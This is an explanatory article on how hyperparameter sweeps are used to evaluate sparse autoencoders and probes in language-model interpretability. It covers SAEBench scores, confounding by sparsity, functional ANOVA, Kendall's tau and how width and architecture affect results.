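# What hyperparameter sweeps reveal about interpretability tools

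## What is swept in a study of dictionaries and probes, and what is measured?

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally, and many of its tools are themselves small trained models. Researchers must choose each tool's size, training data and other settings, called hyperparameters. In a hyperparameter sweep, they train many versions of a tool, varying one or more settings, and compare the versions' scores to find the best one or to learn which settings matter. Sparse autoencoders and probes are two such tools, and both take a network's internal activations as input.

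Dictionaries and probes both work on a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small research model. Single entries are hard to interpret because the same entry may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked from one proposed explanation, superposition, in which the network represents more features than the vector has entries. Each feature then gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. If this is right, any one activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. The directions the model itself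 uses are its true features, and nobody has a list of them.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The full set is called the dictionary, and its width is the number of directions it contains. Each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is called a latent or learned feature. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description.

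Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, write the standard version in three lines. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function):

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's value in z and adds the results up:

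x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many millions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but training works by following slopes, and L0 is a count, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the L1 penalty stands in for L0. They also explain that the directions normally have a fixed length of one because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every latent value tiny and every direction long, with no gain in sparsity.

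As a toy example, suppose the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with constants 0, 0 and −0.5, and the decoder constant is zero. The encoder's sums are −1, −2 and 4.5, which ReLU turns into z = (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

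Two other codes would reproduce x exactly but have a higher loss. The code (3, 4, 0) has a penalty of 7, so the loss is lower with one latent than with two. The code (0, 0, 5) has a penalty of 5, so the loss is lower with a value of 4.5 than with the correct value of 5. This second effect is shrinkage, a bias of the L1 penalty toward latent values that are too small.

### Six ways to enforce sparsity

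In these sweeps, an SAE's architecture means the method used to keep most of its latents at zero. The oldest method discussed here is ReLU with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations of the latents that remain active. Much of the later work tries to avoid this shrinkage.

- Gated SAEs split the encoder in two. One path decides whether a latent is on, the other sets how strong it is, so the sparsity penalty need not distort the strength.
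- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each token and zero the rest. There is no penalty and no λ; in the toy case, with k = 1, training would have no reason to hold the third latent below 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought this design to language models.
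- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a batch of tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the n × k largest values across n tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, and a token's code no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.
- Matryoshka SAEs change what the dictionary must achieve. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary, and the loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the nesting so that early latents would hold general concepts and later ones specific concepts. In their language-model experiments BatchTopK supplies the sparsity itself.

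### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a text is in French. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and uses the logistic function σ to convert the result into a probability: p = σ(w·x + b). Probes differ from SAEs mainly in using labels. Researchers train an SAE on unlabelled activations and work out afterwards what its latents respond to.

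Probing is the older practice. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. They caution that an accurate probe establishes that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A k-sparse probe combines the two tools. The researcher runs labelled text through an SAE, picks the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on only those k values. If one latent is enough to recognise French, the dictionary has something close to a "French" latent.

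### What a sweep varies

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of each of two base models, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They varied the architecture (the six above and a variant of the L1 penalty), the width (roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents) and the target L0 (six values from 20 to 640). They kept everything else fixed, including the number of training tokens (500 million), the learning rate (the size of each training step, 0.0003), the text collection and the order of the data. For some of the SAEs they also scored checkpoints saved during training, which makes training length a variable too.

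Other sweeps vary what this one held constant. Gao and colleagues tried many learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend to large ones. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Researchers can also change the training text or the training seed, the random number that fixes an SAE's initial weights and, in some studies, the order of its data. They vary the seed to see how much results change by chance, not to find a good seed. If two seeds of one design differ as much as two designs do, researchers learn little from comparing the designs. Sweeps of probes vary a partly different set of choices, which commonly includes the layer, the token position, the training data and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

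Researchers can set sparsity directly in some dictionaries but not in others. With TopK they choose k, whereas with an L1 penalty they choose λ and training determines L0. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their penalty-based SAEs may miss the intended L0 values. Anyone comparing a TopK dictionary with a ReLU dictionary therefore has to measure L0 in both.

### Reconstruction scores, and why they cannot be the goal

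The most direct score for an SAE is its reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. One minus this ratio is the explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A value of 0.8 means the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation.

Explained variance treats all variation alike, whether or not the model makes any use of it. Loss recovered is a score of faithfulness, meaning how well the model's behaviour survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The researcher runs the model three times and records its next-token prediction loss each time:

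loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. If these losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98.

The share of loss recovered overstates how good an SAE is, because the baseline sets the whole activation to zero. That damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

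Even with a better baseline, perfect reconstruction can be worthless. In a dictionary of unlimited width with exactly one latent active at a time, some latent's direction matches any given activation, just as (0.6, 0.8) points exactly at (3, 4) in the toy case. The SAE picks that latent, scales it to the right length and makes no error. Explained variance and loss recovered are both 1, and L0 is also 1, the sparsest description possible. But the dictionary is a lookup table with an entry for every direction an activation can take, and it has not broken anything into parts. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both use this case to argue that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is not what researchers ultimately care about. At the opposite extreme, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, also reconstructs perfectly if it keeps all its components,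 but nearly every one of them is active on every token.

The pressure toward sparsity also affects real, finite dictionaries. If "red" and "triangle" are separate features that often occur together, a "red triangle" latent can represent both with one active latent instead of two, which Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a general concept such as punctuation. Both make the code sparser but move the dictionary away from the concepts the model may be using.

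In an early sweep in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the L1 penalty and found a smooth trade-off between error and L0, with no bump or knee at which to stop. If activations were sums of a definite number of features, the error might have fallen steeply until L0 reached that number and then leveled off. Cunningham and colleagues took the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse parts, but added that confirming this would need many more experiments. The sweep did not identify a correct L0, so in practice the choice had to rest on other scores.

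### Scores for concepts and interventions

Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a meaning that can be put into words. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. In SAEBench, the set has ten random texts and four chosen because they activate the latent, and the score reflects the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents. Baseline accuracy is high because, for a latent that is rarely active, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times in 14.

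Sparse probing measures the accuracy of k-sparse probes on labelled tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. The original SAEBench version uses five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113.

The absorption score measures the extent of feature absorption, a defect in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive on that word. The "starts with S" latent then fails to activate on some S words, and these gaps are hard to predict. To find them, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary probe for each first letter and use its direction as the reference. On words where the main latents for a letter fall short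 of that reference, they compute how much of the SAE's signal along the probe's direction comes from other latents, as a share of the total. If the main latents contribute 1 unit and the others 3, absorption on that word is 0.75. The published score is one minus the average, so higher is better.

The remaining scores involve intervention. RAVEL tests whether editing some latents can change one fact without changing related ones. The experimenters copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decode the result and put it back into the model. The model should then place Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still complete a sentence about the local language with "French" (the isolation score). The overall score is the average of the two.

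Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately bad classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it can rely on gender. They then set to zero the few latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy before the change, A_abl is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the oracle's accuracy is 0.90, the score is 0.5.

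Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train one probe per profession, zero the latents most important for, say, accountants, and see which probes lose accuracy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the score as the accuracy lost by the targeted probe minus the average loss of the others. If the targeted probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 5, the score is 0.15. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, although the paper's text also treats a high score as good.) An eighth SAEBench score, unlearning, is the closest to a practical task. Researchers suppress latents linked to dangerous biology and check that the model gets worse at questions on that subject but not at unrelated ones.

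### Why every score is a proxy

L0 and explained variance are exact measurements of what they name, but like all the other metrics, they are proxies for a dictionary's quality. Researchers use proxy metrics because they cannot measure that quality directly. In the post that introduced the first version of the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) conceded that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". The direct test would be to compare the dictionary with a list of the model's true features and count the matches, but no such list exists for a language model.

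Human labels cover only concepts that somebody thought to label, and the model's features may not match those concepts. Chanin gives the example of the concept "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A dictionary that recovered both features perfectly would need two latents to detect the letter, so it could score lower on a one-latent probe than a dictionary that wrongly merged them.

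## When does a sweep show that a design choice causes a result?

A design choice causes a difference in score if changing that choice, and no other setting, would change the score. Even if a score measured a dictionary's quality perfectly, one architecture might outscore another because its dictionaries were also wider, less sparse or trained on more text. How well a sweep supports a causal claim depends mainly on why the settings differ from run to run.

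### Designed sweeps, natural experiments and observational comparisons

In a designed sweep, the researcher sets every variable. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this in their SAEBench sweep by holding fixed everything they did not deliberately vary. If two SAEs in the sweep differ only in architecture, a difference in their scores comes either from the architecture or from chance, and training more seeds shows how large chance differences are. However, the sweep used a single learning rate. If that rate suits TopK SAEs better than Gated SAEs, the sweep correctly measures the effect of switching architecture at that rate, but not the effect of switching when each architecture has its own best rate.

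In a natural experiment, something outside the study causes variation that is as good as random. Suppose a power failure ends half of a laboratory's training runs early, regardless of what they were training. Comparing the interrupted runs with the others would show the effect of training length almost as well as an experiment. Hardly any SAE study strictly fits this description. Researchers often reanalyse dictionaries trained by somebody else, who chose the widths and sparsity levels on purpose, so the collection is still a designed sweep. Training seeds are random, but they are also part of the design because the researcher draws them.

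In an observational comparison, tools released by different groups differ in many ways at once. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) compared their new SAE design with published dictionaries, including some from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. They acknowledge that the Gemma Scope dictionaries had different training data, a different number of training tokens and only roughly the same sparsity as their own. The new design did better on SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks, but any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Their comparison with SAEBench's own TopK dictionaries is stronger evidence because those had the same width and k, and they used checkpoints from about 30 million tokens into training, close to the 28.7 million tokens of their own runs. But the learning rates still differed (0.0002 against 0.0003).

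### How the worse architecture can have the better average

A sweep can mislead when the architectures it compares have different mixes of settings. In an invented example, architecture B scores 0.02 higher than architecture A at an L0 of 50 and at an L0 of 200, and both architectures score higher when more latents are active. If each has ten runs, but most of the A runs have an L0 of 200 and most of the B runs an L0 of 50, A could have the higher average score.

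| Architecture | Score at L0 50 | Score at L0 200 | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (2 runs) | 0.80 (8 runs) | 0.78 |
| B | 0.72 (8 runs) | 0.82 (2 runs) | 0.74 |

A's pooled mean is (2 × 0.70 + 8 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.78, and B's is (8 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.82) / 10 = 0.74, so the worse architecture looks better by 0.04. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. L0 is a confounder because it affects the score and is correlated with architecture in these runs. More runs in the same proportions would only estimate the same misleading means more precisely. With five runs for each combination of architecture and L0, the pooled means would be 0.75 for A and 0.77 for B, which correctly shows B ahead by 0.02.

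The same error can occur in real sweeps. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores correlate strongly with sparsity, so a change in sparsity can be mistaken for an improvement in method. They therefore advise anyone with a new method to train dictionaries at several L0 levels between 20 and 200 and evaluate them against directly comparable baselines.

Researchers who already have an uneven collection can repair the comparison in two ways. A matched comparison sets A against B at the same L0 and then averages the differences, which gives 0.02. A regression fits an equation to all 20 runs:

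score = 0.70 + 0.02·b + 0.10·h

Here b is 1 for architecture B and 0 for A, and h is 1 for an L0 of 200 and 0 for an L0 of 50. The coefficient 0.02 is the estimated effect of switching from A to B at a given L0. Regression can also use runs that have no exact match, which helps when L0 takes many values, but the estimate is reliable only if the assumed form of the equation is close to correct.

Neither repair can correct for a variable that nobody recorded or separate two variables that always change together. For example, if one group trained every run of architecture A and another group trained every run of architecture B on different text, no adjustment could separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the text.

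### Sparsity as a setting and as an outcome

In the example, the researcher sets L0, as in TopK. In a ReLU SAE, L0 is an outcome of training, like the score, and depends on the penalty weight λ, the text, the learning rate and the length of training. A design choice can then affect the score partly by changing L0, and a comparison at equal L0 leaves out that part of the effect.

Suppose a researcher trains a ReLU SAE for twice as long and leaves the sparsity penalty λ unchanged. L0 falls from 80 to 50, which lowers some score by 0.05, while better-trained latents raise it by 0.03. Longer training therefore lowers the score by 0.02. If the researcher instead lowers λ until L0 is back at 80, longer training raises the score by 0.03. Both are correct measurements of the effect of longer training, the first with λ held fixed and the second with sparsity held fixed. Someone choosing a dictionary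 at a given sparsity probably wants the second, but researchers need to state which one they measured.

How researchers match L0 also matters. Retuning λ and training again is still an experiment. Picking runs with similar L0 from a finished collection is riskier, because two different designs with the same L0 usually reached it with different values of λ. The L1 penalty also shrinks latent values, so the two dictionaries may differ in shrinkage as well as in design.

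Matches are also often imprecise. JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds, so Noroozi and colleagues had to pair each of their dictionaries with the Gemma Scope dictionary of nearest L0. On one layer, this worked well for k = 40 and k = 80, where the matches had L0s of 41 and 82. For k = 320, the nearest match had an L0 of 445, so the two dictionaries still differed considerably in sparsity.

Matching can change the question even when the researcher controls the matched quantity directly. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE in which each direction has only a few nonzero entries, so the dictionary needs much less storage. Giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same number of learned decoder values requires making it narrower. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, one such match cut the ordinary SAE from 16,384 latents to 240. Mendoza-Smith points out that this changes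 the sparse-coding problem as well as the parameter budget. The reason for training an SAE is to represent more features than the activation has entries, and a dictionary of 240 directions can't do that for activations with 2,048 entries.

### Dividing the variation among the settings

When a sweep varies many settings, researchers also want to know which ones matter most. Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) splits the total variation in a score into a part for each setting and a part for each combination of settings. It is an old statistical technique that Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, made practical for large sweeps. The calculation goes as follows:

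1. For each value of a setting, average the score over all combinations of the other settings. This is the marginal mean.
2. Subtract the overall mean. What is left is the setting's main effect.
3. For each pair of settings, take the average score at each pair of values and subtract the overall mean and both main effects. What is left is their interaction. Larger groups of settings work the same way.
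4. Divide the variance of each of these effects by the total variance. The result is the effect's share of the variation, or its importance.

The four scores in the table above, weighted equally, have a mean of 0.76. The marginal means are 0.75 and 0.77 for the architectures, and 0.71 and 0.81 for the L0 levels. The main effect of architecture is thus ±0.01, with variance 0.0001, and that of L0 is ±0.05, with variance 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0026, so L0 accounts for 96% of it and architecture for 4%. There is no interaction, because B's advantage is the same at both L0 levels.

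If B scores 0.78 instead of 0.82 at an L0 of 200, it is better than A by 0.02 at the lower L0 and worse by 0.02 at the higher one. Both architectures then have a marginal mean of 0.75, so the main effect of architecture is zero, although the choice matters at either level. The interaction, which means that the effect of one setting depends on the value of another, accounts for 6% of the variation, and L0 accounts for the rest. A researcher can detect an interaction with a factorial design, which combines the values of several settings, but not by varying one setting at a time around a single default.

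Averaging over all combinations would normally take far too many runs, so Hutter and colleagues fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the runs they have and calculate the averages from its predictions. They checked this on an algorithm that sorts documents by topic, for which they had results for all 288 combinations of three settings. A forest trained on 100 of these results gave averages close to the true ones. Batch size accounted for 65% of the variation in the algorithm's predictive performance. Another 18% came from the interaction between batch size and a setting that controls how fast the algorithm forgets earlier data. That setting mattered much more when batches were small.

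The method is less reliable when an automatic optimiser chose the runs. An optimiser tries settings that look promising given the earlier scores, so its runs cluster in good regions and the forest has little data for predicting scores elsewhere. Hutter and colleagues also analysed optimiser logs from a machine-learning package with 768 settings. For one dataset, a log held only about 99 runs. They averaged over 25 such logs, and the largest effect, the choice of model class at 53%, is probably real, but small effects from so few runs are less trustworthy.

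As *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out, an importance share also does not show whether to raise or lower a setting, so one has to look at the marginal means for that. A few very bad runs can also distort the shares. In one set of neural-network results described in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations of settings had such high errors that every individual setting looked unimportant. The paper proposes repeating the analysis on only the best configurations.

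Such an analysis can include chance as a source of variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and scored ten checkpoints of every run. For most scores, the seed and the checkpoint accounted for more of the variance than the choice of variant did.

### Kendall's tau, pooled and within groups

Sweeps can also test whether one score predicts another, for example whether more interpretable dictionaries are also more useful. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores. Take every possible pair of runs. A pair is concordant if the run with the higher value on one score also has the higher value on the other, and discordant if the order is reversed. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

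τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Confounding affects it just as it affects a mean. Here are four invented dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, L0 50 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| B, L0 50 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| A, L0 200 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| B, L0 200 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

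Of the six pairs, the four that cross L0 levels are concordant and the two within a level are discordant, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. At each L0 level, the more interpretable dictionary is less useful, even though the positive τ across all pairs makes interpretability and usefulness seem to increase together.

The within-group version of tau shows this. For each setting, it groups runs that differ only in that setting, calculates tau within each group, and averages over the groups. Here the result is −1 for architecture and +1 for L0, so the average over settings, written Ψ, is 0.

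This version comes from research on a different problem, predicting a network's generalization gap (its error on new data minus its error on the training data). Theorists had proposed many measures for this, most of them computed from the trained weights, but had usually tested them on a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. They gave each of seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, three values and trained an image classifier for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset supplied the remaining networks.

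A deliberately poor predictor shows the weakness of the pooled tau. It ranks networks correctly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, yet its pooled tau was 0.362. This is close to the 0.373 of the path norm, a serious candidate that combines the weights along every path from input to output. Their within-group scores, Ψ, were much further apart, at 0.11 for the poor predictor and 0.311 for the path norm.

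A high Ψ does not prove causation, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They set each network's depth but not its path norm, so when only depth varies, it may change both the path norm and the generalization gap without either affecting the other. They therefore also tested whether a measure still carries information about the gap once up to two of the hyperparameters are known. They could not condition on all seven, because no variation would be left to explain. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It applies Jiang and colleagues' within-group tau to a sweep of 90 SAEs. A designed sweep can show that an architecture changes both interpretability and usefulness, but the evidence linking those two scores is still observational.

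### What an average over a sweep can hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) criticizes Ψ for being an average of averages. A measure that is right in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth has a low average error, but its failure in the tenth refutes any theory meant to cover all ten. The paper proposes judging each measure by its worst case.

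Researchers compared pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks for each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one comparison. An average would probably have hidden some of these failures. For example, in a few shallow, narrow networks, some measures based on the size of the weights rose as the training set grew, although more data generally reduces the gap.

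The worst case is a severe standard because almost any measure will fail somewhere, given enough comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues also report how each measure does on the easiest 90% of comparisons and for each hyperparameter separately. These breakdowns are more informative than either the average or the maximum. One measure did well at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, and almost all of its failures came from one of the two image datasets. An average over typical settings may be enough for somebody who wants a good default architecture, but a claim about why an architecture works ought to hold when the results are broken down this way.

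Dziugaite and colleagues also excluded pairs of networks whose gaps differed by less than the error in estimating them, and they dropped a comparison if too many of its pairs were that close. For changes in width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained. Jiang and colleagues did not use such a filter. Without one, a measure's score depends partly on whether it predicts the direction of differences that may not exist.

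### Why an effect may not hold outside the range of the sweep

On CIFAR-10, one of the image datasets, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than a coin flip on average. Both may be right about the networks they trained. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and none of the later study's networks did. Dziugaite and colleagues say this kind of difference can lead to opposite conclusions. If dropout changes the effect of depth, a result from one set of networks may not hold in the other.

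A setting's share of the variation depends on the range swept, even when settings don't interact. In the first invented example, L0 accounted for 96% of the variation when it ranged from 50 to 200. If the score rises in a straight line with L0 and the sweep covers only 50 and 60, L0's share falls to about 10% and architecture's rises to about 90%, though neither effect has changed. Hutter and colleagues found something similar in CPLEX, an optimisation program. On one set of problems, single settings explained 55% of the variation in its performance overall, but only 2% within the best quarter of configurations. Most of the overall variation came from settings that were best left at their defaults, so these settings could not explain any improvement over the defaults.

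Small changes outside a sweep's range can also reverse a trend. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, re-examined the path norm, which had done well on average in both earlier studies. They trained an image classifier on growing amounts of data. The path norm fell steadily as the data grew when they used SGD with momentum, a common training algorithm. When they used Adam, another common algorithm, at the same learning rate, the path norm started about a million times smaller and moved up and down. The classifier's test error barely differed between the two algorithms.

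On the small model Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith's storage-saving SAE beat ordinary SAEs of equal storage by 0.10 to 0.21 in loss recovered. It did worse than them on two larger models, by about 0.01 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.060 to 0.115 on Llama-3.2-1B. A sweep on Pythia-70M alone would have led to the wrong recommendation for the larger models. To find the reason, Mendoza-Smith kept the trained dictionaries and replaced both encoders with a slower search for the best latents. One of the Llama gaps shrank from 0.060 to 0.007, so most of it came from the encoder rather than the dictionary. For a less compressed version on the same model, the gap shrank only from 0.115 to 0.082, so the encoder accounts for less than a third of that gap.

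## Which design choices change the scores of dictionaries trained on language models?

In the SAEBench sweep, Karvonen and colleagues varied architecture, width and L0 together, so they could measure the effect of each at several values of the others. Seven architectures, three widths, six target L0 values and two base models give 252 possible settings, and the collection has just over 200 SAEs, or about one per setting. They report no repeats with other training seeds.

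The sweep therefore has no direct measure of chance variation. An architecture's lead is more convincing if it holds at all six L0 levels than if it appears at only one. But the six runs are not independent repeats, because every SAE saw the same text in the same order. If that order suited one architecture, all of its runs would benefit. The SAEBench results on architecture and L0 below are for the 65k-latent dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, where differences were clearest. Measured L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200.

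### Architecture

The ranking of architectures depends on the score. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. (P-annealing gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it acts more like a count of active latents.) At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly vanished, but p-annealing and ReLU still scored lower than the others.

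Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction, but at an L0 of 40 to 200 they had the best results on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported margins of 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. The lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

The nested training loss can explain both the weaker reconstruction and the lower absorption. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and the word "short" has the activation (1, 1). An ordinary SAE can absorb the general latent into a "short" latent that points along (1, 1), so it can reproduce the activation exactly with one active latent.

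Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has the general latent in its first group and the "short" latent in a later one. The full dictionary makes no error in either of the following cases, so the total error comes from the first group. If the general latent is off, the first group returns (0, 0), a squared error of 2. If the general latent is on and the "short" latent adds only (0, 1), the first group returns (1, 0), an error of 1. Training therefore favours keeping the general latent on. This word then needs a second active latent, which at equal L0 leaves the SAE one fewer to use elsewhere, and it reconstructs slightly worse overall.

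The lead on SCR and TPP counts for less than it first did, because Chanin later found both scores unreliable.

ReLU SAEs scored worst of all the architectures on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, and about level with the others on unlearning. At an L0 above 200, they had the best accuracy for probes that use a single latent, but the margin was small, and sparse-probing scores differed little between architectures overall. Every SAE clearly beat a probe on a single entry of the original activation, which reached an accuracy of 0.65.

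Reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably predict the other scores. P-annealing, for example, consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered, a reconstruction score. An architecture's lead can also shrink on a larger test of the same ability. The new design by Noroozi and colleagues did better on SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks but made only marginal gains on the much larger sae-probes collection.

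### Width

As dictionaries grew from 4k to 65k latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for all architectures. Absorption worsened for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR, measured by setting 20 latents to zero, fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting lowers SCR in wider dictionaries. Suppose a narrow dictionary represents gender with 10 latents and a wide one with 60, including separate ones for pronouns, first names and job titles. Zeroing 20 latents removes the whole concept from the narrow dictionary but only a third of it from the wide one, so SCR falls. Each of the 60 latents also has a narrower meaning that is easier to describe, so interpretability rises. A Matryoshka SAE has to keep some general latents in its early groups, which should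 limit the drop in SCR.

A simpler explanation for the decline is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the 16k and 65k dictionaries at six intervention sizes, from 5 to 500 latents, and the decline persisted in most architectures. But each comparison removes the same number of latents at both widths, so the share removed is still four times smaller in the wider dictionary. Zeroing 20 latents in the 16k dictionary and 80 in the 65k one would be a stricter test. In the same comparison, SCR also improved with width for ReLU SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with the splitting account because these SAEs have no nested groups. This result also contradicts the paper's main text, which names Matryoshka as the only architecture whose disentanglement improves with width.

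The basic pattern also holds outside the sweep. Karvonen and colleagues scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16k to 1M latents on several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wider dictionaries again scored better on loss recovered and interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

How much of this is due to width alone is less clear, because three other things changed with it:

- Compute grew in proportion to width. All SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much computation as a 4k SAE. The sweep shows the effect of width for a fixed amount of data, not for a fixed budget.
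- Wider SAEs need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small. By that rule, 16 times the width needs about five times the tokens, so the widest SAEs may have been the furthest from finished.
- The best learning rate probably changed. In the same work, the highest learning rate at which training converged was proportional to one over the square root of the width, which makes it four times lower at 65k than at 4k. SAEBench used one rate for all widths.

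The summary chart of these width trends averages all results with an L0 between 40 and 200 for each architecture and width. The architectures have different mixes of L0 values in that range, so readers can't use the averages to rank them, as Karvonen and colleagues warn. A separate breakdown by L0 compares the 16k and 65k widths without this averaging.

### The earlier scaling laws for width and sparsity

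Before SAEBench, Gao and colleagues found that wider TopK SAEs were generally better on all their measures, including faithfulness, one-latent probes and the quality of simple explanations. They did not measure absorption or SCR, the scores that later fell with width. They also found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal L0 and that its advantage grew with width.

For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted the reconstruction error L, as a share of the variance, to the width n and the number of active latents k:

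L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

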